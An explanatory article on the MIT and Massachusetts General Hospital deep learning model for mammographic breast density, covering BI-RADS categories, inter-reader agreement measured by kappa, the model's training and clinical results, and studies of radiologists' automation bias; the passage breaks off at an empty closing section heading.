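# The MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital deep learning model for breast density

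## What breast density is and why radiologists disagree about it

The MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital density model is a neural network, a program that learns a task from labelled examples. It rates breast density on screening mammograms, X-rays used to find cancer early in women without symptoms. The MIT computer scientist Regina Barzilay and the graduate students Adam Yala, Tal Schuster and Kyle Swanson built it with Constance Lehman, the director of breast imaging at Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH) in Boston, according to MIT News' *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer*. MGH has used it in routine care since January 2018, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density*.

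The model had been running for about eight months when MIT and the social enterprise Community Jameel launched the Jameel Clinic, a centre for this kind of work, on 17 September 2018, as MIT News announced in *Abdul Latif Jameel Clinic for Machine Learning in Health at MIT*. Barzilay became one of its first two faculty leads on 3 October, according to Community Jameel's *Regina Barzilay, James Collins, and Phil Sharp to lead the MIT Jameel* (2018). Later that month, when *Radiology* published the paper on the density model, she told MIT News that moving MIT's algorithms into clinics was "a charter of the new center".

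### The four grades and why they matter

Breast density is the amount of glandular and fibrous tissue in the breast relative to fat. On a mammogram, glandular and fibrous tissue looks white and fat looks dark. Radiologists in the United States grade density by eye, using four categories from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a reporting standard that the American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains. The table gives the current wording from the ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) next to the percentage bands from an older edition of BI-RADS, as listed in the review *How Does ACR BI-RADS v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026).

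| Category | Current wording | Share of dense tissue, fourth edition (2003) | Two-way split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | almost entirely fatty | under 25% | non-dense |
| B | scattered areas of fibroglandular density | 25–50% | non-dense |
| C | heterogeneously dense, which may obscure small masses | 50–75% | dense |
| D | extremely dense, which lowers the sensitivity of mammography | over 75% | dense |

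Density matters for two reasons. Dense tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram, so dense tissue can hide a tumour, which radiologists call masking. Women with dense breasts are also more likely to develop breast cancer, regardless of masking. Schijf and Smithuis, in *BI-RADS v2025 Manual*, report that women with extremely dense breasts have 1.6 times the odds of cancer of women in the scattered category, while women with almost entirely fatty breasts have 0.6 times the odds. The odds are therefore about 2.7 times as high in the densest category as in the least dense.

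Tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices, can reduce masking. Schijf and Smithuis note that it raised the number of cancers found in dense breasts from 4.5 to 5.8 per 1,000 women screened. It does not change the underlying cancer risk, though, and a single BI-RADS grade has to represent both masking and risk. Gastounioti, Desai and colleagues (2022) criticise the scale for this in *Artificial intelligence in mammographic phenotyping of breast cancer risk*, since estimating a woman's risk and estimating what her mammogram might miss are different tasks.

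### From percentages to masking

The fifth edition of BI-RADS, published in 2013, dropped the percentage bands because, Kaplan and Aydemir explain, radiologists' visual estimates had disagreed with software that calculates tissue volume, and the gap widened as the amount of dense tissue grew. Radiologists now judge whether any part of the breast is dense enough to hide a small mass. A breast with 35% dense tissue belonged in category B under the fourth edition, but under the fifth it belongs in category C, which counts as dense, if that tissue sits together in one solid patch.

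Radiologists rated more mammograms as dense under the new rule. Seven breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms once under each edition, and the share they put in the two dense categories rose from 46.7% to 57%, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported. The increase was much smaller in routine practice. Health Imaging's *New BI-RADS guidelines may multiply dense-breast counts* describes a comparison by Abid Irshad and colleagues of 19,066 assessments under the fourth edition with 16,907 under the fifth, all by the same five radiologists. Dense ratings rose by 2.3 percent overall, and only two of the five radiologists increased theirs. Perhaps radiologists apply the written definition more closely in a test than at work, where they keep to their habits.

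The density model was trained on mammograms that MGH took between January 2009 and May 2011, according to the abstract of the *Radiology* paper, *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning*. Radiologists graded those images before the fifth edition of BI-RADS existed, but the model came into use when that edition was current.

The latest revision, BI-RADS v2025, keeps the four density categories. It renames the heading "breast composition" to "breast density" and adds the federal rules on telling patients about their density (ACR, 2025), though the college's summary form still uses the old heading. The emphasis on masking is, if anything, stronger. Hall (2026) reports in *Thirteen Takeaways on BI-RADS v2025 Changes for Mammography, Ultrasound and Breast MRI* that the manual gives more weight to the densest region than to the overall percentage of dense tissue. According to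 Schijf and Smithuis, radiologists record the higher grade when a woman's two breasts differ.

### How far radiologists differ

Deciding what "may obscure small masses" requires considerable visual judgment, but radiologists also disagreed widely under the percentage bands. Brian Sprague of the University of Vermont led a 2016 study, co-authored by Lehman, of how 83 radiologists in Pennsylvania, Vermont, New Hampshire and Massachusetts rated density in ordinary practice. Together they rated 36.9% of mammograms dense, but the share for individual radiologists ranged from 6.3% to 84.5%, as DOTmed's *Dense breasts?* reported. The variation extended beyond a few outliers, since a quarter of the radiologists rated fewer than 28.9% of their mammograms dense and another quarter rated at least 50.9% dense.

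Some of the variation between radiologists could reflect differences in their patients, because younger and thinner women tend to have denser breasts. But when Sprague's group adjusted for age, race and body mass index, the gap between the lower and upper quartiles narrowed only from 22.0 to 20.9 percentage points. Even among women in their fifties with a body mass index between 25 and 30, one radiologist called 6% of mammograms dense and another called 84% dense. Use of the "extremely dense" category varied far less than use of "heterogeneously dense". Most of the disagreement is over whether breasts belong in category B, which counts as non-dense, or category C, which counts as dense.

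The study also compared women's consecutive mammograms. For 34,271 women, a different radiologist read the second mammogram, on average 1.2 years after the first, and 17.2% of these women switched between dense and non-dense. Breast density falls with age by only about 1% a year, and the switches went in both directions. Of the women with a dense first result, 27.0% had a non-dense second one, and 11.4% of those with a non-dense first result had a dense second one. When the same radiologist read both mammograms, 10.0% of women still switched, so a change of reader accounts for only part of the instability.

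Sprague's group had no physical measurement of density to compare with the grades, so the study cannot show whether the radiologist at 6.3% or the one at 84.5% was more accurate. Its Massachusetts data came from practices affiliated with Brigham and Women's Hospital, so the spread may be different among the MGH radiologists whose grades were used to train the density model.

### What follows from a dense rating

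The first consequence for a woman whose breasts are rated dense is a letter telling her so. In 2018, 30 states required mammography centres to notify women with dense breasts, according to MIT News. *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density* (Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues, 2022) puts the number at 38, and AJMC's *Breast Density Disclosure Now Mandated for Mammograms* (2024) puts it at 39 plus the District of Columbia. A federal rule now covers the whole country. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it on 10 March 2023 and began to enforce it on 10 September 2024, according to FDA's *Important Information*.

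Under this rule, the report to the doctor must contain one of the four BI-RADS categories, and the summary for the patient must contain one of two fixed statements, "dense" or "not dense". Patients read in both statements that dense tissue makes cancer harder to find and raises the risk of developing it. Only the "dense" statement adds that "other imaging tests in addition to a mammogram may help find cancers". A radiologist choosing between B and C is therefore also deciding whether the patient is told about other imaging tests.

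The other tests are supplemental screening, usually ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). AuntMinnie's *Breast density assessments can be unreliable* (2016) reported that Joy Melnikow and colleagues reviewed 24 studies and found that supplemental screening of women with dense breasts finds more cancers but also produces more false positives. Professional bodies weigh these benefits and harms differently. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists does not recommend routine extra tests for women whose only risk factor is dense tissue, though it tells clinicians to comply with the notification rules, according to PcMED Project's *FDA Finalizes New Mammography Dense Breast Notification Rule*. According to Kaplan and Aydemir, the European Society of Breast Imaging prefers MRI as the supplemental test for women with dense breasts and high risk, and ultrasound where MRI is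 unavailable. Schijf and Smithuis describe the European position more strongly, as advice to consider MRI instead of mammography for women with dense breasts.

Density is also used to calculate the Tyrer–Cuzick score, a standard estimate of a woman's breast cancer risk, and a high score can qualify her for genetic testing or further imaging (Watanabe, Retson and colleagues, *Mammographic Breast Density Model Using Semi-Supervised Learning Reduces Inter-/Intra-Reader Variability*, 2023). Sprague thought the laws put too much weight on the measurement. He told Reuters, in remarks that DOTmed quoted, that density assessment "was never intended to be something that really dictated screening decisions".

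### Measuring agreement with kappa

Raw percentages of agreement flatter readers, because two people who graded mammograms at random would still match on many of them. Kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each category. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

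Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 mammograms, each calls 40 of them dense, and they agree on 82. By chance, both would say "dense" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the mammograms and "non-dense" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.52. Then κ = (0.82 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.63. If each had called only 10 mammograms dense and they had still agreed on 82, κ would be 0, because that is the agreement expected by chance.

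The first set of numbers is close to real results. In Sprague's study, different radiologists read the two mammograms in each of 34,271 pairs, and the dense or non-dense result matched 82.8% of the time. The same calculation on those pairs also gives a κ of about 0.63.

With four categories, plain kappa treats a disagreement between A and B as no better than one between A and D. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Under linear weights the credit falls in equal steps with distance: 1 for the same category, 2/3 for neighbouring categories, 1/3 for categories two steps apart, and 0 for A against D. In symbols, the weight for grades i and j, numbered 1 to 4, is

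w_ij = 1 − |i − j| / 3

The formula for κ stays the same, but p_o is now the average of these credits over the pairs of grades the readers gave, and p_e is the average over the pairs expected by chance. With only two categories, the weights are 1 and 0, so weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa. For Sprague's pairs, the four-category weighted kappa is about 0.59.

Linear weights deduct the same third of a point for a disagreement between B and C as for one between A and B, although only the first changes which notification letter the woman receives. A four-category κ therefore needs to be reported alongside the agreement figure for dense versus non-dense.

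Watanabe and colleagues follow the convention that κ values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement, values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement, and values above 0.80 almost perfect agreement. Gastounioti and colleagues report that radiologists' κ for density ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 across the literature. In Watanabe's study, seven experienced readers working without software had an average κ with each other of 0.70 for four density categories and 0.77 for dense versus non-dense.

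Radiologists seem to have agreed slightly less after BI-RADS moved from estimating the proportion of dense tissue to judging what that tissue might hide. In *Effects of Changes in BI-RADS Density Assessment Guidelines (Fourth Versus Fifth Edition)* (2016), five radiologists graded 104 examinations twice under each edition. Weighted κ between readers fell from 0.65 under the fourth edition to 0.57 under the fifth, and readers' agreement with their own earlier grades fell from 0.84 to 0.77. Five readers are a small sample, but the drop fits the change in what they were asked to assess.

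Kappa measures how much readers agree, not whether they are right, which is hard to check for breast density. Gastounioti and colleagues note that measuring the true value would require removing the breast, and that outlining dense tissue by hand is too slow for large collections of images. They also note that radiologists' grades, though variable, still strongly predict who will later develop breast cancer. Researchers training a model on tens of thousands of mammograms usually have only these grades to use as labels.

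## How the model was trained and how well it matched radiologists

The density model assigns a digital mammogram to one of the four BI-RADS density categories. It uses a ResNet-18, a standard network design for recognising images, according to Gastounioti and colleagues. Its input is a processed mammogram, with contrast adjusted for radiologists to read, rather than the raw data from the detector. All the mammograms used to develop the model came from machines made by one manufacturer, Hologic.

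### From image to grade

ResNet-18 is a convolutional neural network with eighteen layers. Its convolutional layers slide small grids of numbers, called filters, over their input and record how closely each patch matches each filter. Early layers usually respond to edges and fine texture, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. The network adds the input of each block of layers back to the block's output, so the block only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes a deep network easier to train. The final layer produces a score for each of the four density categories, and the model assigns the category with the highest score.

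The developers did not write rules for what dense tissue looks like. They gave the network random mammograms together with the original readings, the grades that radiologists had assigned in routine care, and training adjusted the filters to fit. Networks of this kind normally turn the four scores, s_1 to s_4, into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + exp(s_3) + exp(s_4)]

The usual measure of error is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the radiologist's grade, y. The error is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The training program changes every filter slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this over many mammograms. The filters have to capture the differences between dense and fatty breasts. According to MIT News, dense breasts appear as compact networks of thick white lines and solid white patches, while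 the networks in fatty breasts look much thinner, with grey throughout.

### The training and test mammograms

The full collection held 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women screened at MGH between 2009 and 2011, originally read by 12 radiologists. Lehman's group trained the network on 41,479 mammograms from 27,684 women and held back 8,677 from 5,741 women as a test set, according to *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning*. About 40% of the mammograms in each set had originally been read as dense.

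The remaining 8,738 mammograms were probably the validation set. Developers use this set to choose settings, such as how long to train, so that the test set stays unused until the end. The three sets are roughly 70%, 15% and 15% of the collection, which is a common split. The same group also used training, validation and test sets for a breast cancer risk model that HealthDay (2019) reported on.

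Experiments by a different team suggest which training choices matter for this task. In *Multi-Institutional Assessment and Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Deep Learning for Automated Classification*, Chang, Beers and colleagues (2020) trained density networks on images from a screening trial, changing one choice at a time. Increasing the training set from 1,247 to 62,316 images raised κ from 0.563 to 0.660, although the last fifth of the images brought no measurable improvement. Starting from a network already trained on everyday photographs mattered even more. Networks that started from random values reached only 0.327, but the team did not tune their settings, so the true gap may be smaller. Architecture made little difference, as four common designs scored between 0.644 and 0.660, a range with no statistically significant differences.

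*Head-to-head comparisons of breast density assessment models using deep learning* (Anant, Hernández López and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with three architectures on Hologic mammograms from St. Louis. All three matched the radiologist's category on 70% to 73% of digital mammograms. There is little reason to think a newer network than ResNet-18 would have changed the MGH results much.

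### Two tests without the model's rating in view

Lehman's group first compared the model's results with the readings radiologists had given the 8,677 test mammograms years before the model existed. Weighted κ was 0.67 (95% confidence interval, 0.66 to 0.68). The group calculated its statistics over 5,000 bootstrap samples, redrawn at random from the data to show how much the results varied. The model gave the same category as the radiologist on 77% of mammograms and the same dense or non-dense result on 87%.

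The model and the radiologist disagreed on whether the breasts were dense in 13% of the test mammograms, or about 1,100. They chose different categories on 23%, so more than half of the mismatches crossed the boundary between B and C, as most disagreements between radiologists do. In Anant's St. Louis data, only about a third of the mismatches crossed that boundary. But that team had chosen its digital mammograms so that each category made up a quarter of them, and ordinary screening includes far fewer almost entirely fatty and extremely dense breasts.

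For the second test, five MGH radiologists graded 500 mammograms drawn at random from the test set. None of them knew the original reading, the model's rating or the other radiologists' grades. The model's κ against their consensus was 0.78, with an interval of 0.73 to 0.82. This interval is wider than the first test's because the sample is smaller, but it lies entirely above it.

### Why the model agreed better with a panel

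A single radiologist's grade depends partly on chance, so a borderline case might get a B one day and a C the next. When five radiologists grade separately, many of these slips cancel out in the consensus. The same model can therefore agree more closely with the consensus than with single readings.

Suppose half of all breasts are dense by some shared standard, and each radiologist applies it correctly 80% of the time, making errors independently of the others. The majority of five radiologists would then be right 94% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time would agree with a single radiologist on 74% of mammograms (κ = 0.48) and with the majority on 85% (κ = 0.71).

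Training has a similar averaging effect. A network trained on tens of thousands of readings by 12 radiologists cannot predict when one of them will make a mistake, so it does best by giving the grade that most of them would give to similar images. The network's grades and the panel's grades both estimate the group's typical opinion, which is a good reason to expect them to agree.

Averaging readers' grades removes only the errors that the readers do not share. If MGH's radiologists all tend to call a certain pattern dense, the panel will too, and so will a model trained on their grades. In Chang's experiments, averaging the outputs of four networks trained on the same labels raised κ only from 0.660 to 0.667, presumably because the networks made mostly the same mistakes.

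### "At the level of an experienced mammographer"

The *Radiology* paper concludes that the model can assess density "at the level of an experienced mammographer". Testing this claim requires knowing how well experienced mammographers agree with each other on comparable images. Chang and colleagues quote a κ of 0.643 between a consensus of five breast radiologists and the original reading, and cite Lehman's paper as the source. The model's κ was 0.78, so it agreed with the panel more closely than the radiologists who first read the mammograms did.

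Chang's team found the same pattern with a much less expert group. At the American College of Radiology's 2019 meeting, 17 volunteers graded mammograms from 1,083 patients. Each patient received about three grades, and the team took the majority vote. The volunteers ranged from students to breast radiologists, and only seven routinely read mammograms. They agreed more with the team's network than with the original radiologist, whether or not they read mammograms.

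| Weighted κ between | MGH model | Network of Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| network and original reading | 0.67 (full test set) | 0.636 |
| network and group of readers | 0.78 (panel of five) | 0.505 (volunteers) |
| original reading and group of readers | 0.643 (panel of five) | 0.463 (volunteers) |

The claim holds if "level" means agreement with other radiologists, because the model's grades agreed with those of MGH's radiologists at least as well as an individual radiologist's did. Yala told MIT News that MGH's "high inter-radiologist agreement" helped the group build a strong model, but a κ of 0.643 is within the usual range for radiologists.

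If "level" means getting the density right, the claim does not hold, or at least nobody can check it this way, because the labels are radiologists' opinions. A model that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce any bias they share. *Breast Dense Tissue Segmentation with Noisy Labels* describes expert labels as "noisy approximations to the ground truth", and its method includes a separate network to model each radiologist's errors. Lehman also treated the question as open, telling Yee in *AI effective for assessing breast density* that "we need to determine what the gold standard for deep learning will be."

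A κ score can also fail to show that a model rates too many or too few breasts as dense. Chang's team trained one version of its network on images drawn at random and another on equal numbers of images from each density category. The two versions had almost the same κ, 0.665 and 0.660, but the first classified 44.4% of the test images as dense, close to the radiologists' 44.1%, while the second classified 49.0% as dense. If a clinic used the second version, more women would get a letter about dense breasts.

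Researchers can also judge a density measure by how well it predicts cancer, which does not depend on radiologists' opinions of density. Gastounioti and colleagues describe Deep-LIBRA, a program that calculates the percentage of dense tissue. Its developers tested it on women with and without breast cancer. Its area under the curve was 0.61, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for four other density methods, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This kind of test covers only cancer risk, not the chance that dense tissue will hide a tumor on a mammogram.

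### Comparisons with other software

Commercial programs for measuring density have matched radiologists more closely in some studies than MIT News reported. MIT News put their κ at no more than about 0.6 and said the MGH model therefore "makes better predictions than traditional models". *Concordance between automated/semi-automated measurement and manual assessment of mammographic breast density* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of density software. κ against radiologists ranged from about −0.4 to above 0.8 for Volpara, the most studied commercial program, and from 0.54 to 0.84 for its competitor Quantra. Several of the high scores date from 2015 and 2016, before the MGH paper appeared.

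These scores do not show that the commercial programs were better, either. The choice of radiologist alone can change the score considerably. According to Robertson's review, *Deep Learning Models for Automated Assessment of Breast Density* (Rigaud, Weaver and colleagues, 2022) compared one version of Volpara with seven radiologists and found κ values from 0.17 to 0.48. The mix of breasts also matters, because almost entirely fatty and extremely dense breasts are easier to grade than those in between.

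Researchers also calculate κ in different ways. Lehman's group used linear weights, which give two-thirds credit for a neighbouring category, while other researchers use quadratic weights, which give eight-ninths. *Comparing Visually Assessed BI-RADS Breast Density and Automated Volumetric Breast Density Software* reports on three radiologists who each graded 250 mammograms twice. They repeated their own grade 75.3% of the time on average, slightly less often than the MGH model matched the original readings, yet their weighted κ was between 0.82 and 0.87. Given the study's mix of categories, that level of agreement gives a κ of about 0.85 with quadratic weights but only about 0.75 with linear ones. A fair comparison of the MGH model with commercial software would need the same mammograms, radiologists and weights.

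Chang's main result is more comparable with the MGH model's because both use linear weights and original readings. The team used 108,230 images from 21,759 women at 33 sites in the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial, with grades from 92 radiologists. Its best version reached a κ of 0.667, nearly the same as the MGH model's 0.67. Many of the researchers worked at MGH, but they trained a separate network on separate data. Their result suggests that training a standard network on routine readings works beyond one hospital's radiologists.

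It does not show that the MGH model itself would work elsewhere. Chang's team also trained networks on images in a single file format, which largely corresponded to the make of machine, and each network did worse on the other formats. Only a network trained on all the formats performed equally well on each. The MGH model was trained only on Hologic images, and its developers say on *OncoServe*, their code-sharing page, that they have tested the system only with Hologic mammograms.

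## How the model ran in the clinic and what acceptance shows

Before 2018, a mammogram taken at MGH went straight to a workstation, where a radiologist read it and chose a density category. With the model, according to MIT News, a separate machine intercepts each scan on its way to the radiologist and assigns it a density rating. Yala said this takes less than a second per image. A screening mammogram usually consists of four images, two of each breast, so the rating takes a few seconds at most. The radiologist sees the rating when opening the mammogram and either accepts it or chooses another category. The radiologist's choice is the final grade.

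Lehman told RSNA that MGH ran every screening mammogram through the model. By October 2018 the model had processed about 16,000 mammograms, according to Barzilay. NVIDIA, which makes the processors the group used for training, put the total at around 18,000.

### From the image archive to the patient's record

In *Machine Learning for Mammography*, a lecture for an MIT course, Yala explained how the group connects its models to a hospital's computers. The hospital's software fetches the images from the picture archive, where radiology departments store their scans, and sends them to a web application that the MIT group supplies. The application converts the images to PNG, runs the model and sends back the result, which the hospital's software writes into the patient's electronic record.

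The web application runs in a Docker container, a package that holds a program and all the other software it needs. The hospital's technical staff can therefore use the model by sending images to an address and reading the reply, without installing or understanding any machine learning tools.

Even that took many hours of Yala's time on site. The application communicates through HTTP, the protocol web browsers use to request pages, but the hospital's programmers rarely used HTTP inside their own network. They wrote their side of the connection in C#, a Microsoft programming language, while Yala worked out what the code had to do. The hospital's computers ran Windows, and the Windows tool for sending several images in one request had a bug. Docker's Windows version also had faults, and a function Yala had written for the container did not work there. The hospital could not use the model until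 someone had solved these problems.

The group later released the software as *OncoServe*, on a public page that Yala created in May 2019. The licence lets anyone use or change the code. A hospital sends the server a mammogram's image files with an identifier, such as the patient's record number, and the server returns the model's rating with the same identifier so the hospital can file the result correctly. The server needs 32 gigabytes each of memory and disk space, which fits Yala's remark to MIT News that hospitals could scale the system up "easily and cheaply".

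The developers list several limits besides the lack of testing on non-Hologic machines. OncoServe does not accept every variant of DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. The density program handles only one mammogram at a time, so a hospital that wanted to try the model on its archive first would have to write its own program to submit them.

The reliance on Hologic images is probably the most serious limitation. Yala told the MIT students that while preparing its cancer model for clinical use, the group found that the model produced different ranges of probabilities for images from different mammography machines. Yala was trying to train the network to ignore the machine, but said the method did not yet work well. If the density model has the same weakness, a hospital with another make of machine could install OncoServe without technical problems and still get ratings that are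 systematically too high or too low.

### The results from January to May 2018

Eight radiologists read 10,763 consecutive mammograms with the model's rating on the screen, according to *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning*. They accepted the model's dense or non-dense result on 10,149 of them (94%) and rejected it on 614. Because the mammograms were consecutive, the group could not have left out awkward cases, and the patient mix matched the one the hospital served.

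A radiologist who changed "heterogeneously dense" to "extremely dense" still counted as accepting the model's result, since both categories are dense. MIT News reports that the model and the radiologist chose the same one of the four categories on 90% of mammograms. On about 4%, or some 450 mammograms, the radiologist therefore changed the category but not the notification letter the patient would receive. Weighted κ across the four categories was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.86).

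Lehman told RSNA that the 6% of ratings radiologists rejected were not necessarily mistakes by the model, because radiologists judge density by eye and differ among themselves. For the same reason, the 94% they accepted were not necessarily correct. A radiologist who accepts a rating has compared it only with a visual judgment made while the rating was already on the screen.

### Why agreement rose

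The model's κ against the original readings was 0.67 in the test set, where no radiologist had seen its ratings. NVIDIA reported that radiologists agreed with the model's dense or non-dense result 87% of the time without seeing it and 94% of the time when they saw it first.

The clinical readings differed from the original ones in more than whether radiologists saw the model's rating. Twelve radiologists had made the original readings years earlier, and the eight who used the model in 2018 may have graded more alike. The move to the fifth edition of BI-RADS should have lowered agreement, if anything, because the model had learned from fourth-edition grades.

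There are two reasons to think that seeing the model's rating accounts for much of the rise. One is that the κ of 0.85 in the clinic is higher than the model's κ of 0.78 with the panel of five, who graded without seeing its ratings, and lies above the upper end of that figure's confidence interval. A model should agree more closely with a consensus than with radiologists working alone, but this one agreed more closely with the individual radiologists in the clinic.

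The other reason is that radiologists often disagree with themselves. In Sprague's study of consecutive mammograms, 10.0% of women switched between dense and non-dense even when the same radiologist read both. The MGH radiologists departed from the model in only 5.7% of cases. The comparison is rough, because some of the women in Sprague's study will have had real changes in density between mammograms. Still, it would be odd for radiologists to agree with the model more often than with their own earlier grades unless its rating was influencing them.

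A simple formula shows why the acceptance rate cannot settle how strong that influence was. Let *a* be the share of mammograms on which the radiologist would have agreed with the model without seeing its rating. Let *s* be the share of the remaining mammograms on which the radiologist switches to the model's result after seeing it. If nobody switches away from the model, the acceptance rate is

A = a + (1 − a) × s

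The MGH study measured A at 0.943. If the eight radiologists would have agreed with the model on 87% of mammograms unaided, as the original readers did, then *s* is 0.56, which means that they accepted the model's rating in more than half of the cases where they would have disagreed. If they would have agreed on 92% unaided, *s* is 0.29. If they would have agreed on 94.3%, *s* is zero and the rating had no effect. The 10,149 accepted ratings are consistent with all three possibilities.

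Many breasts lie close to the boundary between B and C, and an undecided radiologist might reasonably switch to the model's rating, since it reflects how colleagues usually grade such images. The developers wanted this. "It shouldn't be a matter of luck," Yala told NVIDIA, meaning that a woman's grade should not depend on who reads her mammogram. Switching becomes automation bias when the radiologist accepts a wrong rating that they would have rejected after a careful look. The hospital's records would show an accepted rating in either case.

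This also weakens MIT News' comparison with commercial software, which relied partly on the 0.85. That figure reflects how often radiologists kept a rating already on their screens, so the 0.67 from the test set is the fair measure of prediction.

### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Researchers have measured automation bias in mammography by deliberately giving radiologists wrong suggestions, but they tested cancer assessment rather than density. BI-RADS has separate categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and researchers can check those assessments against biopsies or later scans.

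In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
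|---|---|---|
| inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, and still gave the wrong answer on more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. But every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment has no unaided readings for comparison. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures to clinical practice, because the AI system was simulated.

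A newer experiment comes closer to the situation at MGH, because its wrong suggestions were off by only one category, and most disagreements about density are also between neighbouring categories. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), had six breast radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: unaided, with AI suggestions, and with AI suggestions plus a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's output. The team shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

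The team also varied when the suggestion appeared. On some mammograms, the radiologists saw it before making their own assessment, as at MGH, and they followed the shifted suggestion in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). On others, they made their own assessment before seeing the suggestion, and they changed a correct first answer to match the wrong suggestion almost as often, in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

Heatmaps roughly halved both rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%. The radiologists seem to have done the heatmap reading last, though, so part of the improvement could come from practice with the images or with the AI. The effect is also smaller in the team's adjusted analysis, where the odds of following a wrong suggestion with a heatmap were 0.56 times the odds without one, compared with about 0.38 times in the raw counts.

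Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Heatmaps may help even less with density, which Kyle Swanson, one of the model's developers, described to NVIDIA as a property of the whole image. A heatmap that covers most of the breast gives a radiologist little to check.

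Showing the model's uncertainty might work better for density assessment. Dratsch suggested to RSNA that AI systems display the probability of each possible output. The density model already computes a score for each of the four categories, so the workstation could show when B and C are nearly tied.

Both experiments included far more wrong suggestions than a working system should produce. In the Milan experiment, half of the mammograms showed cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. Pesapane's team presents its results as evidence that the bias exists and can be reduced, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in practice.

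Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how readers performed with a commercial AI product and the real errors it made. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with it. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer gaze pauses on those images, 0.44 per second with AI compared with 0.47 without.

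When the AI marked something harmless as suspicious, however, the readers correctly cleared 39% of these healthy mammograms, up from 21% when they read alone. So they did not follow the AI in everything, though they were poor at noticing what it had failed to mark. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had little experience of working with AI, and their behaviour might change with practice.

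It is unclear whether radiologists would follow a density model more or less readily than a cancer detector. A wrong density grade does less harm than a missed cancer, and no biopsy will reveal it, so a busy radiologist has less reason to dispute the model's grade. But a radiologist can judge the density of a whole breast at a glance, while a small tumour is easy to overlook if the AI hasn't marked it. If the MGH radiologists would have agreed with the model unaided in 87% of cases, and gave way in a third of the remaining cases, about the rate in the Milan experiment, their acceptance rate would have been about 91%. Automation bias of that size could explain more than half of the rise from 87% to 94%, but not all of it.

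### Recording the radiologist's grade first

MGH could have separated these causes by asking radiologists to enter a density grade before they saw the model's rating. The workstation would then show the rating, and the radiologist would confirm or change the grade. The first grades would give *a*, the unaided agreement, for the same radiologists, patients and BI-RADS edition as the final grades. The changes between the two would give *s*. Pesapane recommends the same order for everyday work, with a one-line note whenever the radiologist and the AI disagree.

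The Milan results suggest that radiologists would still defer to the model under this order, but there would be a record each time they did. A study of trainee radiologists, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked them why they had changed their first assessments. Some said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said that they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed their confidence but not the category, the main reason was trust in the AI.

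A panel of other radiologists could test whether the changes were improvements by grading the same mammograms without seeing the model's rating or the original radiologist's first or final grade. If the final grades were closer to the panel's than the first grades were, the model would be correcting individual slips, but if they were further away, radiologists would be giving up sound judgments. Like the earlier panel, this one would measure agreement among radiologists, not the true density.

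A simpler option is to hide the rating on a random selection of mammograms. The radiologists would read the others as usual, and the two groups would differ only in whether the rating was visible. If the true agreement rates were 87% without the rating and 94% with it, about 300 mammograms in each group would give a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference. Differences between the eight radiologists would raise the number needed somewhat, but in early 2018 MGH was collecting 600 screening mammograms in little more than a week.

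Hiding some ratings permanently would also help a hospital notice changes in the model's performance. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, whose editorial on the British experiment Hall quotes, warns that an update to the mammography machine or the AI can alter the results without experienced radiologists noticing. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local images. The acceptance rate is a poor way to detect such changes, because if radiologists tend to follow the model, they will keep accepting its ratings after they begin to drift.

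## What changed in density reports, and what came after

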